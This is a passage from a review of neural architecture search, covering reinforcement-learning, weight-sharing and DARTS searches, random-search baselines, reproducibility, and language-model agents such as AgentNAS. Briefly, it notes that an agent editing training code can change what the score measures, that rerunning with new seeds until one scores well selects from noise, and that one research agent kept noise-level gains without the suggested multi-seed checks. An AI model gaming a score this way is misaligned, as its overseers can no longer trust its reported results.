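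The correction penalizes computation and dense connections because the BlockQNN paper reports that blocks with more of both tended to have lower final accuracy. This is surprising, since if bigger blocks learn more slowly, a short run underrates them and the correction should favor computation. The paper supports the formula with a plot in which the corrected reward follows final accuracy more closely than early accuracy does. The link between more computation and lower accuracy may be specific to this menu and recipe. It evidently doesn't hold for width, since widening the best small network made it more accurate. Another team would have to train a sample of its own candidates in full before it could trust the values of 1 and 8.

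Zhong and colleagues developed a faster version of BlockQNN that predicts each block's accuracy instead of training the block. Its search finished in 20 hours on one GPU, less than a hundredth of the GPU time the original used. They describe the result as comparable to the original's, although average accuracy rose less during the faster search.

### Sharing weights between candidates

Pham and colleagues pointed out that the earlier programs trained each network at length, measured its accuracy, and then threw away its weights. Their method, ENAS (Efficient Neural Architecture Search), keeps the weights. It builds one large network, which researchers often call a supernet, that contains every option at every position. Each candidate is a path through this network, so two candidates that both use a size-3 convolution at position 4 use the same weights there.

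The search then works as follows:

1. The controller draws a candidate, and the program trains that candidate's part of the supernet on one small batch of images. It draws a new candidate for the next batch and continues until it has gone through the training set once.
2. The program freezes the shared weights. The controller draws more candidates, and the program measures each one's accuracy on a single batch of validation images, without training it.
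3. REINFORCE updates the controller with these accuracies as rewards, typically for 2,000 steps.
4. The program returns to the first step, and repeats the cycle 310 times in the CIFAR-10 experiments.
5. At the end, the controller draws several candidates. The program scores each on one validation batch and trains the best from random weights.

Scoring a candidate now takes a moment instead of minutes or hours. On one GPU, ENAS found a complete network in about seven hours. The network's error was 4.23%, slightly below the 4.47% of Zoph and Le's design before widening. Pham and colleagues calculate that ENAS cut GPU-hours by a factor of more than 50,000, though newer chips account for some of the reduction. A search for cells took 11.5 hours and reached 3.54% error, compared with 3.41% for NASNet.

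The scores are rough. If validation batches have 128 images, as the training batches do, the measured accuracy of a network that is right 80% of the time varies by about 3.5 points from batch to batch. The controller can average out this variation over thousands of draws, but the final choice between candidates depends on one batch.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the agent as well. Ordinary training can't switch between types of layer, so DARTS uses all the options at once. Each connection in a cell outputs a weighted mixture

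ō(x) = Σₒ [exp(αₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(αₒ′)] × o(x)

where o(x) is the result of applying option o to the input x, and the number αₒ sets how much that option contributes. The options are four kinds of convolution, two kinds of pooling, an identity and a "zero" that stands for no connection. All the α's start at zero, so each option begins with an eighth of the total. A small increase in one α shifts the mixture slightly towards that option, and the program can calculate whether the shift would reduce the error.

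DARTS divides the training images into two halves. It alternates between adjusting the α's to reduce the error on one half and adjusting the network's weights to reduce the error on the other. When Liu and colleagues used all the images to adjust both the α's and the weights, the best cell's error rose from 2.76% to between 3.56% and 4.16%, probably because the α's then favoured options that helped the network memorise the training images. After 50 epochs, DARTS keeps the two strongest inputs to each point in the cell, with the strongest option for each, and deletes the rest. It then builds a larger network from the cell and trains it from random weights.

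Strictly, DARTS should fully train the weights for each new mixture before judging a change to the α's. That would bring back the original computational load, so DARTS approximates the fully trained weights with a single training step. A version that skips this step to save computation had an error of 3.00%.

| Search | GPU-days | How it saves | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQNN | 80–100 | Short training | 6.92% |
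| Zoph and Le | 22,400 | None of these methods | 3.65% |
| BlockQNN | 96 | Blocks, short training | 3.54% |
| NASNet | 2,000 | Cells | 3.41% (2.65% with cutout) |
| ENAS, cells | 0.45 | Cells, shared weights | 3.54% (2.89% with cutout) |
| DARTS | 4 | Cells, shared weights, mixtures | 2.76% with cutout |

Cutout blanks out a random square in each training image, which makes the final network more accurate whatever its architecture, so differences of a few tenths of a point in the last column are weak evidence about the search methods. The compute figures come from several generations of chips, and the one for DARTS covers four runs but leaves out a further day for choosing between their cells. These details are too small to explain differences of several hundred times in compute.

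### Why the ranking may be wrong

Candidates in a supernet share weights. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) notes that this prevents any single architecture from reaching its best performance. The loss distorts comparisons between candidates because some need more specialised weights than others. ENAS also has a feedback loop. The controller more often samples the candidates it already favours, so their weights get more training and their scores improve further.

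Liu and colleagues acknowledge another gap in DARTS, which is that it trains a mixture of options on each connection but delivers a network with only one option per connection. An option that contributes 20% of a connection's output can beat one that contributes 19%, and the program then deletes the other 80%. Because all the options must fit in the GPU's memory together, the search also uses a smaller network, with 8 cells instead of the final 20.

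In *To Share or Not To Share*, Pourchot, Ducarouge and Sigaud (2020) measured how closely such rankings match the true order. They used NASBench-101, a table of accuracies for about 423,000 separately trained networks. They trained supernets on the full collection and on six subsets of it, scored 1,000 candidates with each, and compared the resulting order with the true one by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

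The correlations were between 0.08 and 0.34 when the supernet was used unmodified. Much of the problem came from batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network using their running averages. In a supernet, those averages come from many different candidates, so they don't fit any one of them. Recalculating them for each candidate, using only four batches of images, raised the correlations to between 0.46 and 0.71. At a correlation of 0.6, the supernet would put about seven in ten pairs of candidates in the right order, assuming both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped.

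The search's success depended more on which candidates the supernet scored wrongly than on how many. In one subset, it gave too high a score to networks with a skip connection, but these were better on average, so the search did well. In another, it gave too high a score to networks whose first operation was a size-3 convolution. Many of those were poor, and the search did worse than picking at random. Pourchot and colleagues found no simple way to tell in advance which kind of error a new search space will produce. Training the ten or twenty highest-scoring candidates separately can reduce the effect of these errors, but it takes more computation.

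### What remains of reinforcement learning

Most successors to these searches have dropped the reinforcement-learning agent. The 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search* describes reinforcement learning as "very prominent in the early days". The review *Advances in Neural Architecture Search* (2024) links the extreme computing demands of those early searches to the later use of weight sharing and estimated scores. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) names weight sharing and evolution as two main lines of work since Zoph and Le. NEAT had already used evolution on much smaller networks.

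Evolutionary search could also take a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues list one such search from 2018 at 3,150 GPU-days, more than NASNet. But evolution doesn't require training a controller, and it works with any scoring method. Jeong and colleagues use it by default to search among variants of a design. They test random search and a relative of DARTS as alternatives, but not a reinforcement-learning agent. They also still use early stopping, training each candidate for 30% of its planned epochs and only the best eight in full.

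Other current work tries to avoid training candidates at all. One method is a zero-cost proxy, a formula that rates a network from a few calculations on its untrained weights. In August 2026, *Bi-EZP* used a language model to guide the evolution of programs that compute such proxies, and *GraphIR* used a language model to guide the evolution of architectures.

Scoring a candidate network now takes much less compute, which helps explain the move away from reinforcement learning. MetaQNN's agent had to learn as much as possible from 2,700 results that each took a lot of compute, and Q-learning with replay was a reasonable way to do that. When scoring takes almost no compute, a simple search can try far more candidates, and getting accurate scores becomes the harder problem. A minority of searches still use reinforcement learning, including those in *Coverage You Can Steer* and *AutoResearch-RL*.

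## Checking reliability: repeated runs and random search

Repeating a search shows whether a new run reaches a similar score and whether it arrives at a similar design. A run can do the first without the second, since very different networks can be equally accurate. Repetition can't show whether the search does better than picking architectures at random. That comparison requires running a random search with the same amount of compute.

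### MetaQNN's ten runs

Baker and colleagues repeated their search ten times on a tenth of the SVHN training images, about 7,000 of them, with the same schedule for ε. The smaller dataset cut each search from about 100 GPU-days to 10, so the ten together took about as much computing as one full search. The best network from each run reached 88.25% accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 0.58 percentage points. At that spread, the best and worst of ten runs typically lie about 1.8 points apart. In all ten runs, average accuracy rose as the agent relied more on its Q-values.

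So the method's results on these digits didn't depend on one lucky start. But the test is weak evidence about CIFAR-10, where a repeat would have been most useful because the best network was 1.9 points ahead of the next. The accuracies also come only from the short training run, so we don't know how much the finished networks would have differed. Baker and colleagues didn't compare the ten winning designs or run a random search on the same images.

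### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose every network in a search space has a true accuracy of exactly 88%, and each measurement is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, roughly the error from using 5,000 validation images. An agent can learn nothing here, because no choice of layers matters. The best score still rises with the number of networks:

| Networks scored | Expected best score | Standard deviation of the best score between repeats |
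|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0% | 0.50 points |
| 10 | 88.8% | 0.29 points |
| 100 | 89.3% | 0.21 points |
| 1,000 | 89.6% | 0.18 points |
| 2,700 | 89.8% | 0.16 points |

The best network in a search of 2,700 would score about 89.8%, and the best in a repeat search would score almost the same. Both would drop to about 88% on new images. Consistent best scores alone are therefore not evidence that an agent has learned anything.

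In a real search, the networks differ in quality, so the winner is usually good as well as lucky, and its score is inflated less than in this example. Baker and colleagues removed this inflation from their main results by using a separate test set, but the 88.25% from the ten runs is an average of ten maximums, so it is probably a little too high.

Luck can also mislead a search while it is running. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) studied this in an evolutionary search that keeps 100 trained networks. At each step, the program draws 25 of them, copies the most accurate one with a small random change, and trains the copy. The usual version then discards a poor network, so one that scored well by luck can stay for the whole search and produce many copies. The paper's version discards the oldest network instead, so an architecture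 can last only if it does well each time the program retrains it. Discarding the oldest worked better in an artificial search space where noise was the only difficulty.

MetaQNN has no such safeguard, because it never retrains a network it has already scored. A language-model agent that reruns an experiment with new seeds until one scores well selects from noise in the same way.

Repeated runs can also score consistently because the search space is full of good networks. If one network in 100 is excellent, 1,500 random draws are practically certain to include at least one, and ten repeats will all look successful. If only one in 50,000 is excellent, the same number of draws has about a 3% chance of including one.

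### The random networks MetaQNN already had

The 1,500 random networks that Baker and colleagues trained for MetaQNN already provide part of the missing control, since they come from the same menu and get the same short training. But the paper gives only their average accuracy and a plot of the distribution, and the comparison needs the accuracy of the best one.

It would help to know the best accuracy in each of the ten runs after 1,500 networks and again after 2,700. Even if the Q-values were useless, drawing another 1,200 networks would sometimes produce a better one by chance. In that case, the best network overall would be among the last 1,200 in 44% of searches. One such result would be weak evidence that the Q-values help, but the probability of it happening by chance in all ten runs would be only about 3 in 10,000.

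A full control would continue the random search until it had used as much GPU time as the agent, then train its ten best networks for as long as the agent's ten best. Matching the number of networks isn't enough, because MetaQNN's random designs are mostly short and probably train faster. Random search would also be a stronger baseline if it picked each network's length first, rather than possibly stopping after any layer, because it would try more of the long designs that did best on SVHN.

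### Random search with a serious budget

Later papers often included a random baseline, but it was weak. Pham and colleagues compared ENAS, which scores candidates using shared weights, against a single random architecture. Liu and colleagues compared DARTS, which adjusts a mixture of layers through ordinary training, against the best of 24 random architectures on CIFAR-10 and the best of 8 on a language task.

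Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about as much computing as DARTS and let it stop training poor candidates early. Each random architecture trained for one epoch, the best quarter trained for four times as long, and so on up to 300 epochs. On CIFAR-10, this procedure evaluated more than 700 architectures in 9 GPU-days.

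They also used the Penn Treebank, a standard set of English text on which a network predicts the next word. The score for this task is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing between, so lower is better. All CIFAR-10 errors below are for networks trained with cutout.

| Search | GPU-days on CIFAR-10 | Average error over ten training seeds | Best seed | Perplexity |
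|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as published | 0.5 for one search | not given | 2.89% (only figure) | 56.3 |
| Random search, early stopping | 9 | 3.03% | 2.85% | 56.4 |
| Random search, shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% | 2.71% | 55.5 |
| DARTS, as published | 5 | 2.76% | not given | 55.7 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% | 2.62% | 55.9 |

Comparing 2.85% with ENAS's 2.89% makes random search look better than it is, because 2.85% is the best of ten results. Li and Talwalkar trained the chosen network from ten seeds, and the results averaged 3.03% with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. With that much variation, the best of ten should be about 2.83% by luck alone. ENAS also needed far less computing for its one reported search.

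DARTS is the better comparison for random search because the two use similar amounts of compute, and DARTS still had a lower error by about 0.25 points. Its lead had been 0.53 points over Liu and colleagues' own random baseline, which had an error of 3.29%. About half of the apparent advantage of DARTS on CIFAR-10 therefore came from comparing it with a weak random search.

On the language task, early-stopped random search nearly matched the published ENAS result. Li and Talwalkar couldn't reproduce that result from the released code and architecture, and Liu and colleagues had measured 58.6 for ENAS with their own training code. DARTS was ahead here as well. A human-designed network with a more elaborate output layer reached 54.4, better than every search in the comparison.

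Li and Talwalkar then tried random search with shared weights. They trained a supernet on randomly chosen paths, used it to score thousands of random architectures, and trained the best ones separately. This method, which uses no agent, slightly beat DARTS on the language task and came close to it on CIFAR-10.

The repeated runs that Li and Talwalkar published make that success look less secure. With new seeds, the perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5, a difference larger than DARTS's lead over early-stopped random search. Six searches on CIFAR-10 gave average errors of 2.85%, 2.86%, 2.88%, 2.95%, 2.98% and 3.00%, so the 2.85% in the table is the best of six.

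Training one chosen network from ten seeds, as in the "average error" column, shows how much its score depends on chance in training, but not what another search would have found. The six searches and MetaQNN's ten runs do show how results differ between searches, although Baker and colleagues trained each network from those ten runs only once.

Li and Talwalkar traced part of the variation to candidate designs changing rank during training. Their rerun of DARTS produced four candidates. The one with the lowest error after 100 epochs had the highest after 600, and the one that was best after 600 had ranked third after 100.

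### What other researchers could reproduce

Li and Talwalkar also looked at 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2018. They checked whether an outsider could rerun each search and get exactly the published result. This requires the search code, the code for the final training, a record of any tuning done on the final network, and the random seeds. None of the papers provided all four. Six had released their search code, but none of those had released the seeds.

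Fixing the random seed doesn't always make a run reproducible. The CIFAR-10 code for DARTS could give different results from the same seed because some of its operations were not deterministic. Li and Talwalkar removed this source of variation from their own version.

Li and Talwalkar distinguish exact reproduction from broad reproducibility, which requires a finding to hold up under new seeds. Exact reproduction is a modest standard, since rerunning a lucky search with the same seed produces the same lucky result. Ten of the 12 papers reported only the best architecture found, presumably from one run. MetaQNN, with ten repeats in 2016, followed better practice than most later work. Researchers usually skipped repeats because of the cost, and Li and Talwalkar's own experiments took several months and tens of thousands of dollars.

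### Searches that clearly beat random choice

Random search did less well in several larger tests. When Zoph and colleagues compared it with their reinforcement-learning controller in the NASNet search space, the controller's best network was over one percentage point more accurate than random search's after 20 epochs. The averages of the controller's top 5 and top 25 networks were also higher, which one lucky score can't explain. But the comparison doesn't show how much either method varied between runs.

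Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each in the same search space, with the same code for building and training networks. Each run scored 20,000 networks and used 450 GPUs for about seven days, or roughly 3,150 GPU-days per run and 47,000 for all fifteen.

Evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search and reached similar final accuracy. Evolution got halfway to its final accuracy in about half the time reinforcement learning took, and its networks needed less computation. Before the comparison, the team had tried five settings for evolution and eight learning rates for the controller. They decided in advance to exclude those trial runs from the results, so that they couldn't pick runs that had gone well.

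Li and Talwalkar object that this random search gave every candidate the same amount of training, when early stopping would have let it try many more. This is a fair criticism of the gap's size, but training every candidate equally seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because evolution and reinforcement learning did the same.

Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *NAS-Bench-101*, made it possible to repeat a search with almost no computing. They defined a small space of cells, with at most seven points, nine connections and three kinds of operation. They trained each of its roughly 423,000 designs on CIFAR-10 three times at each of four lengths, from 4 to 108 epochs. The runs, more than five million in all, took over 100 years of computing time on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. A search program can now look up a design's accuracy in milliseconds instead of training it.

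Using this table, they ran each search method 500 times. They scored a run by its regret, the gap between the average test accuracy of the network it chose and that of the best network in the table. Evolution and two forms of Bayesian optimisation began to outperform random search after the equivalent of training about 25 networks. These three methods reached random search's final result about five times as fast and then kept improving. A third Bayesian method, which Bergstra and colleagues had used for their image classifiers, did no better than random search.

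Reinforcement learning began to beat random search at about the same point as the best methods did, but it approached the optimum much more slowly. Ying and colleagues wrote their own version, which uses REINFORCE to adjust a separate set of probabilities for each choice. They chose this design because a recurrent controller like Zoph and Le's had done worse in their tests. The result does not apply to Q-learning, which clearly beat random search when Wang and colleagues tested it on the same table.

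Li and Talwalkar suggest reporting how many times as much computing random search would need to match a method's results, which they call the "multiple of random search". On NAS-Bench-101 it is about five for the best methods in Ying and colleagues' comparison. That is a substantial saving in computing, but much smaller than the saving from scoring candidates more efficiently.

The 500 runs also show that a single run can be misleading. Each method's final regret varied about tenfold from run to run, so two teams that each ran one search per method could easily rank the same two methods in opposite orders.

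After 108 epochs, validation and test accuracy had a correlation of 0.999 across the table. Networks that did well on the validation images nearly always did well on the test images, so selecting them by validation accuracy was only a minor worry here. However, the table covers networks of widely varying quality, and even with a correlation that high, validation accuracy could rank the few best networks in the wrong order.

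Later tables include *NAS-Bench-201* (2020), which covers 15,625 designs on several datasets and suits weight-sharing searches. Those searches could not use the first table directly. Both tables are still used, for example in *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), a study of Bayesian optimisation. However, both cover small search spaces with a fixed training recipe. A method that finds the best of 15,625 designs may perform no better than others in a space of billions.

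### How much the search space and the recipe explain

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating The Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used an even simpler opponent than random search. For each seed, they drew one random architecture and trained it fully, without comparing it with any others. They did this for ten seeds and ran each search method ten times in the space that DARTS uses:

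| Method | Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One random architecture | 96.48% | 0.18 |
| BayesNAS | 95.99% | 0.25 |
| DARTS | 96.62% | 0.23 |
| ENAS | 96.76% | 0.10 |
| NAO | 96.86% | 0.17 |

NAO uses a neural network to predict candidates' accuracy, and BayesNAS is a Bayesian relative of DARTS. Yu and colleagues conclude that the leading methods are no better than random choice. Their significance tests don't quite support this for CIFAR-10, where ENAS and NAO beat random choice by more than chance would explain. But the advantage is small. NAO leads by 0.38 points, which means its networks make about a ninth fewer errors than a randomly chosen network.

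A random network from this space is already 96.48% accurate. MetaQNN's random networks averaged 52.25% accuracy on SVHN, an easier dataset, so its agent had to learn to avoid many failures. The people who designed the later search spaces had removed most such failures beforehand, which left less for the search program to do.

Yu and colleagues also tested how much weight sharing was to blame, using the NAS-Bench-101 table. If the best architecture from n runs has rank r among N, the chance that n random draws contain nothing better is

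(1 − r/N)ⁿ

(The paper's printed formula subtracts this from one, but its figures match the version here.) With shared weights, the best architecture from ten ENAS runs ranked 96,939th, which gives a 7% chance of beating ten random draws. When ENAS learned from the true accuracies in the table, its best architecture ranked 4,610th and the chance rose to 90%. The same change raised NAO's chance from 62% to 92%.

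This is good evidence that the controller can learn when its rewards are accurate, but the comparison favors ENAS. Each ENAS run without weight sharing looks up many fully trained networks, while the random baseline looks up only one per run. A single run of random search that looked up 100 networks and kept the best would beat rank 4,610 about two-thirds of the time.

Pourchot and colleagues compared weight sharing with plain random search, giving both the same total time. They used a supernet to pick up to 20 candidates from 10,000 random ones, and included the time spent training the supernet and scoring the candidates in the total. They repeated the random search 500 times. Weight sharing rarely gave a significant improvement.

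The training recipe can matter more than the search. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight search methods on five datasets. They measured each method's improvement over the average random architecture from the same search space, trained with the same recipe, so that a good space or recipe gave no advantage. Many methods struggled to beat that average. By this measure, NAO's gain in the table above is 0.4%.

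Yang and colleagues found that accuracies in the DARTS space are so close that changing the random seed can change how the architectures rank. The arrangement of cells, which people fix by hand, mattered more than the operations the program chooses inside them. The ranking also changed between networks with 8 cells, the size DARTS uses in its search, and networks with 20, the size of its final network. Techniques used in the final training affected the published scores more than the choice of architecture did. For example, adding cutout lowered NASNet's error by 0.76 points, twice NAO's lead over a random network.

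How well random search does depends on the search space. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) calls it an extremely strong baseline, but points out that its successes come from spaces already known to contain good architectures. According to the later survey *Neural Architecture Search*, it does poorly in large, varied spaces. That survey draws partly on *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020), which compared the two methods in a series of increasingly difficult spaces. A weight-sharing search there takes about as much compute as training 15 to 30 random networks, so the random baseline used that many. All the random networks had to run within a millisecond of the same target time, because otherwise the weight-sharing search might have won by choosing slower networks.

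A strong result for random search therefore partly reflects how well people chose the options it draws from. Learning can still help, as the tests by Real and colleagues and by Ying and colleagues show. The gains were clearest when the program had accurate scores and a large budget.

### Whether searches agree on a design

A search method can choose the same design in every run without that design being good. Yu and colleagues cut the language-model search space down to 32 designs and trained each one ten times, so they knew the true ranking. ENAS picked the same design in all ten runs, but that design had a validation perplexity of 69.99, slightly worse than the average of 69.69 for the whole space. The best design had 65.38. DARTS picked different designs in different runs, and none was in the top five.

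Disagreement between repeated searches can be harmless, however. In NAS-Bench-101, eleven other architectures are so close to the best one in accuracy that three training runs can't separate them. Two descriptions can also stand for the same network, for example when they list the same operations in a different order. Ying and colleagues measured similarity by counting the single changes needed to turn one cell into another. When two cells are more than about six changes apart, the accuracy of one is practically no help in predicting the accuracy of the other.

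Baker and colleagues could have made a simpler check by comparing the networks from their ten runs. Their published SVHN designs all come from one search, and three of the five best begin with the same three layers: 128 filters of size 1, then 256 of size 5, then 128 of size 5. The five best CIFAR-10 networks all begin with different layers. The SVHN networks share an opening because the agent's last networks were mostly variations on its top-ranked design. If other runs had produced the same opening, that would suggest it suits the data, but if each run had produced its own, the agent was probably repeating whatever had worked early on.

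Separate methods can also agree for a bad reason. *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (2019) found that several searches favour wide, shallow cells. These cells learn quickly, so they score well in a short training run even if other cells would end up more accurate.

### A checklist for a claimed search result

- Ask what random search achieved in the same space, with the same training recipe and the same total computing. The total should include training any supernet and tuning the search method. One random network, or eight, is not a serious opponent.
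- Find out how often the researchers repeated the whole search. Ten training seeds for one chosen network don't count as ten searches.
- Compare averages with averages. If one side reports its best seed and the other a single run, the difference may be luck.
- Check how many candidates the winner beat, and whether anyone scored it again on data that had no part in choosing it.
- Look up the accuracy of an average random network from the space. If it is already close to the winner's, most of the credit belongs to whoever designed the space.
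- See whether the rival networks had the same augmentation, length of training and number of weights.
- If the search used short training or shared weights, look for a sample of candidates that the researchers also trained in full, and compare the two rankings.
- Look for the code, the seeds, the final designs and the unsuccessful runs. Without the unsuccessful runs, nobody can tell how much selection went into the published number.

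## When a language model designs the network and runs the research

MetaQNN's agent started with every Q-value at 0.5 and trained 1,500 random networks before it used anything it had learned. A language model has already learned from a large part of the published research on neural networks, so it can suggest a skip connection before anyone has trained a candidate. It also writes code, so it can propose any network that a program can express, and people don't have to list the permitted layers beforehand.

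An agent that edits training code can sometimes change what the score measures. MetaQNN's agent could only choose layers, so it had no way to alter the test, though a mediocre design might still score well by luck.

### A search space written by a language model

Jeong and colleagues' AgentNAS divides the work between a language model and a conventional search. In the first phase, the model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main runs) acts as a planner. At each step it can run code to examine the dataset, propose up to eight networks, or stop. It also proposes a training recipe for each network, including the learning rate and number of epochs. A second instance of the model writes the code, and the program trains each network briefly. The planner then receives a ranking of all the networks so far and summarizes what worked before proposing more. After at most 160 networks, the program fully trains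 the eight best and keeps the one with the best validation score as the starting network.

In the second phase, the model divides the starting network into slots, where the search can swap one part of the network, such as a group of convolution layers, for another. The model writes up to eight alternatives for each of up to 20 slots, which allows about 10¹⁸ combinations. Some slots between existing parts start empty so that the search can add a step there. In a preliminary experiment, making a slot for every operation gave about 10⁹⁰ combinations, so Jeong and colleagues had the model design larger blocks.

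The third phase uses regularized evolution, the method that discards the oldest network in its population, to try up to 160 combinations of slots. The language model doesn't choose anything in this phase.

Jeong and colleagues tested AgentNAS on 17 tasks, such as finding cosmic rays in Hubble telescope pictures and recognising hand gestures from muscle signals. For seven of the tasks, they told the model the shape of the data and how they would score the results, but not what the data represented. AgentNAS beat every published result in the comparison on 11 of the 17 tasks. Its error on CIFAR-100 was 15.5%, compared with 19.4% for the best competitor, a network designed by experts. The best network MetaQNN designed for CIFAR-10 had an error of 27.14% on CIFAR-100.

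The starting networks from the first phase already beat the published results on ten tasks. The slots and evolution added only one more win, on classifying heart rhythms, though they improved the score on 15 of the 17 tasks, sometimes by very little. The largest gain was on Spherical, a version of CIFAR-100 with the photographs projected onto a sphere, where the error fell from 45.1% to 38.7%.

### Fast gains, then a stall

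The model needed the results of its trials, as well as its prior knowledge, to find a much better architecture than its first one. In one task, a network must count the different categories among four CIFAR-10 pictures in a grid. The model's first working network had an error of 69.6% after full training. By the end of the first phase, the error was down to 11.2%. When Jeong and colleagues had the model keep its first network and use the 160 trials only to improve the training recipe, the error was still 57.2%.

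Asking a language model for more proposals eventually stopped helping. Jeong and colleagues ran three language models on six tasks and allowed up to 480 proposals, in batches of 160, as long as the validation score kept improving. They compared this with switching to evolution once the proposals stopped improving. For several combinations of task and model, switching gave a better network for the same total number of trials. They suggest this is because the model makes each proposal almost independently, whereas evolution systematically recombines parts of networks.

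The main results come from one run per task. To see how much they depended on chance, Jeong and colleagues repeated the whole process with ten random seeds on the six tasks. In the table below, ± marks standard deviations, and lower scores are better.

| Task | Best published result | Language model alone | After slots and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical photographs | 48.23% | 47.42% ± 4.01 | 45.21% ± 3.93 |
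| Four-picture grids | 7.72% | 10.34% ± 2.93 | 9.09% ± 3.35 |
| Chess results from board positions | 31.17% | 36.59% ± 3.14 | 34.59% ± 2.82 |
| Hand gestures | 6.37% | 8.10% ± 1.63 | 8.21% ± 1.46 |
| Identifying the language of a word | 2.08% | 1.64% ± 1.31 | 2.10% ± 1.50 |
| Fluid flow (relative error) | 0.0080 | 0.0057 ± 0.0013 | 0.0066 ± 0.0020 |

The slots and evolution gave a statistically significant improvement on the first three tasks but made the average slightly worse on the other three. The 38.7% error on Spherical was one of the best of ten runs, which averaged 45.2%. AgentNAS had also won the language-identification task in the main run, but its average is marginally behind the published result. Repeating all 17 tasks could therefore change the count of 11 wins by a few.

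Jeong and colleagues also replaced evolution with random search over the same slots. Each method found the better network on three of the six tasks. The biggest difference was on Spherical, where evolution's network had an error of 38.7% and random search's had 44.0%. But each method ran only once, and scores on that task vary by about 4 points between runs.

The choice of search space made a much clearer difference. On the four-picture grids, random search reached an error of 11.3% after trying 160 combinations of slots. In einspace, an earlier space that builds networks from basic operations, random search tried 1,000 networks and got no lower than 69.1%. As in the DARTS space, random search did well with the slots because most of the options were already good, but here a language model, rather than people, had written the options.

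Not every model can do this reliably. Qwen3.6, a smaller open-weight model used by Jeong and colleagues, designed good starting networks but wrote some faulty alternatives for the slots. On language identification, the error rose from 2.4% before the search to 52.9% after it.

Telling the language model what its data represents can help or hurt. In one task, the network must predict the last digit of the product of three handwritten digits. When Jeong and colleagues told the model what the data was, the error fell from 3.5% to 1.0%. On the chess task, it rose from 31.4% to 35.3%. In the logs, the model compared several basic types of network when it didn't know what the data was, but went straight to a chess-specific design when it did, which may explain the higher error. The 4-point difference is not much larger than the normal variation between runs, so the logs are better evidence for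 this explanation than the scores are.

### One agent and about a hundred experiments

In AgentNAS, people decided when the model would design networks and when evolution would take over. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a single agent that handled more of the research. At University College Dublin, the agent proposed experiments, wrote their code, ran them on a shared computing cluster, interpreted the results and kept a research log.

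Safdar and Saadeldin asked the agent to improve an unusual vision transformer. A transformer is a network built around attention, a calculation that compares the items in a set and mixes information between those that match. In a standard vision transformer, the items are patches of the picture. Theirs allowed attention only between feature maps. They wanted to know whether such a network could compete with standard designs, and they picked an unfamiliar problem so that the agent couldn't copy a known recipe.

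The agent changed one thing per experiment. It wrote down its reasons, edited the code or settings, and submitted a training job. It kept the change if the accuracy beat the current best and reversed it otherwise. Over ten weeks, it ran about 100 experiments, which took about 2,400 GPU-hours.

| Phase | Dataset | Changes kept | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 36% | 69.67% → 95.10% |
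| 1b, with access to research papers | CIFAR-10 | 38% | 95.10% → 96.59% |
| 2, larger network | CIFAR-100 | 32% | 81.34% → 83.37% |
| 3 | ImageNet | 2 of 18 | 77.65% → 77.91% |

The first experiment raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.4 points, or 79.5% of the total gain of 26.9 points. The agent had added a feedforward layer, a small network that processes each item after the attention step. Standard transformers have one in every block, but the starting network lacked it. Safdar and Saadeldin's records class this experiment as a change of settings, which means the code already included the option. The agent was right to switch it on, but the gain was large mostly because the starting network was weak.

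The later experiments on CIFAR-10 still reduced the error from 8.9% to 3.4%. Most of that reduction also came early. In the first six experiments, the agent kept four changes, with an average gain of 5.7 points. It kept five changes in the next seven experiments, with an average gain of 0.3 points, and only six in the 29 after that, with an average gain of under 0.2 points.

Some of the changes the agent kept improved accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04 percentage points, or one to four images in 10,000. Each experiment was a single training run, so some of these gains were probably noise. The instructions had suggested testing results with several random seeds, but the agent never proposed doing so.

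### Keeping only improvements

The Dublin agent kept a change only if it improved the best score, which made the search greedy. This resembles running MetaQNN with ε at zero, except that the Dublin agent tried something new each time instead of rebuilding the same network. Every new design was one change away from the current best, so the agent could never build on a design that had scored lower.

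The agent would therefore miss any two changes that helped only when combined, because it would reverse the first before trying the second. The rule also prevented the agent from returning to an earlier design and developing it in another direction.

Safdar and Saadeldin think that this rule explains most, but not all, of the agent's preference for small changes. After a bold idea failed, the agent proposed safe ones for several experiments, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. Near the end of the project, it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation on the design it already had. Safdar and Saadeldin didn't test a different rule on the same problem, so how much of the preference comes from the rule and how much from the model is their interpretation.

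They recommend keeping several promising designs at once and requiring an untried mechanism every few experiments. The second recommendation would work much like setting ε above zero. *FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, also stresses exploring widely. With only about 100 experiments, though, each exploratory experiment uses 1% of the total, compared with less than 0.04% in MetaQNN's search.

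### What people contributed

Safdar and Saadeldin published a full list of their interventions:

1. Before the first experiment, they wrote the research question, the design constraints, the compute limits and the procedure for each experiment.
2. During phase 1, they told the agent to stop checking on jobs it had submitted and wait for a signal.
3. Before phase 1b, they gave it access to research papers, permitted changes to the code, and required it to cite earlier work or say that an idea was its own.
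4. Before phase 2, they chose a harder dataset, allowed a larger network and reminded the agent to retune its training recipe.
5. During phase 2, they pointed out that progress had stalled and asked for structural ideas.
6. Also during phase 2, they made the agent read its whole log at the start of each session and write a summary of its findings.
7. Before phase 3, they required bold ideas, asked the agent to assess how new each one was, and listed five possible directions.
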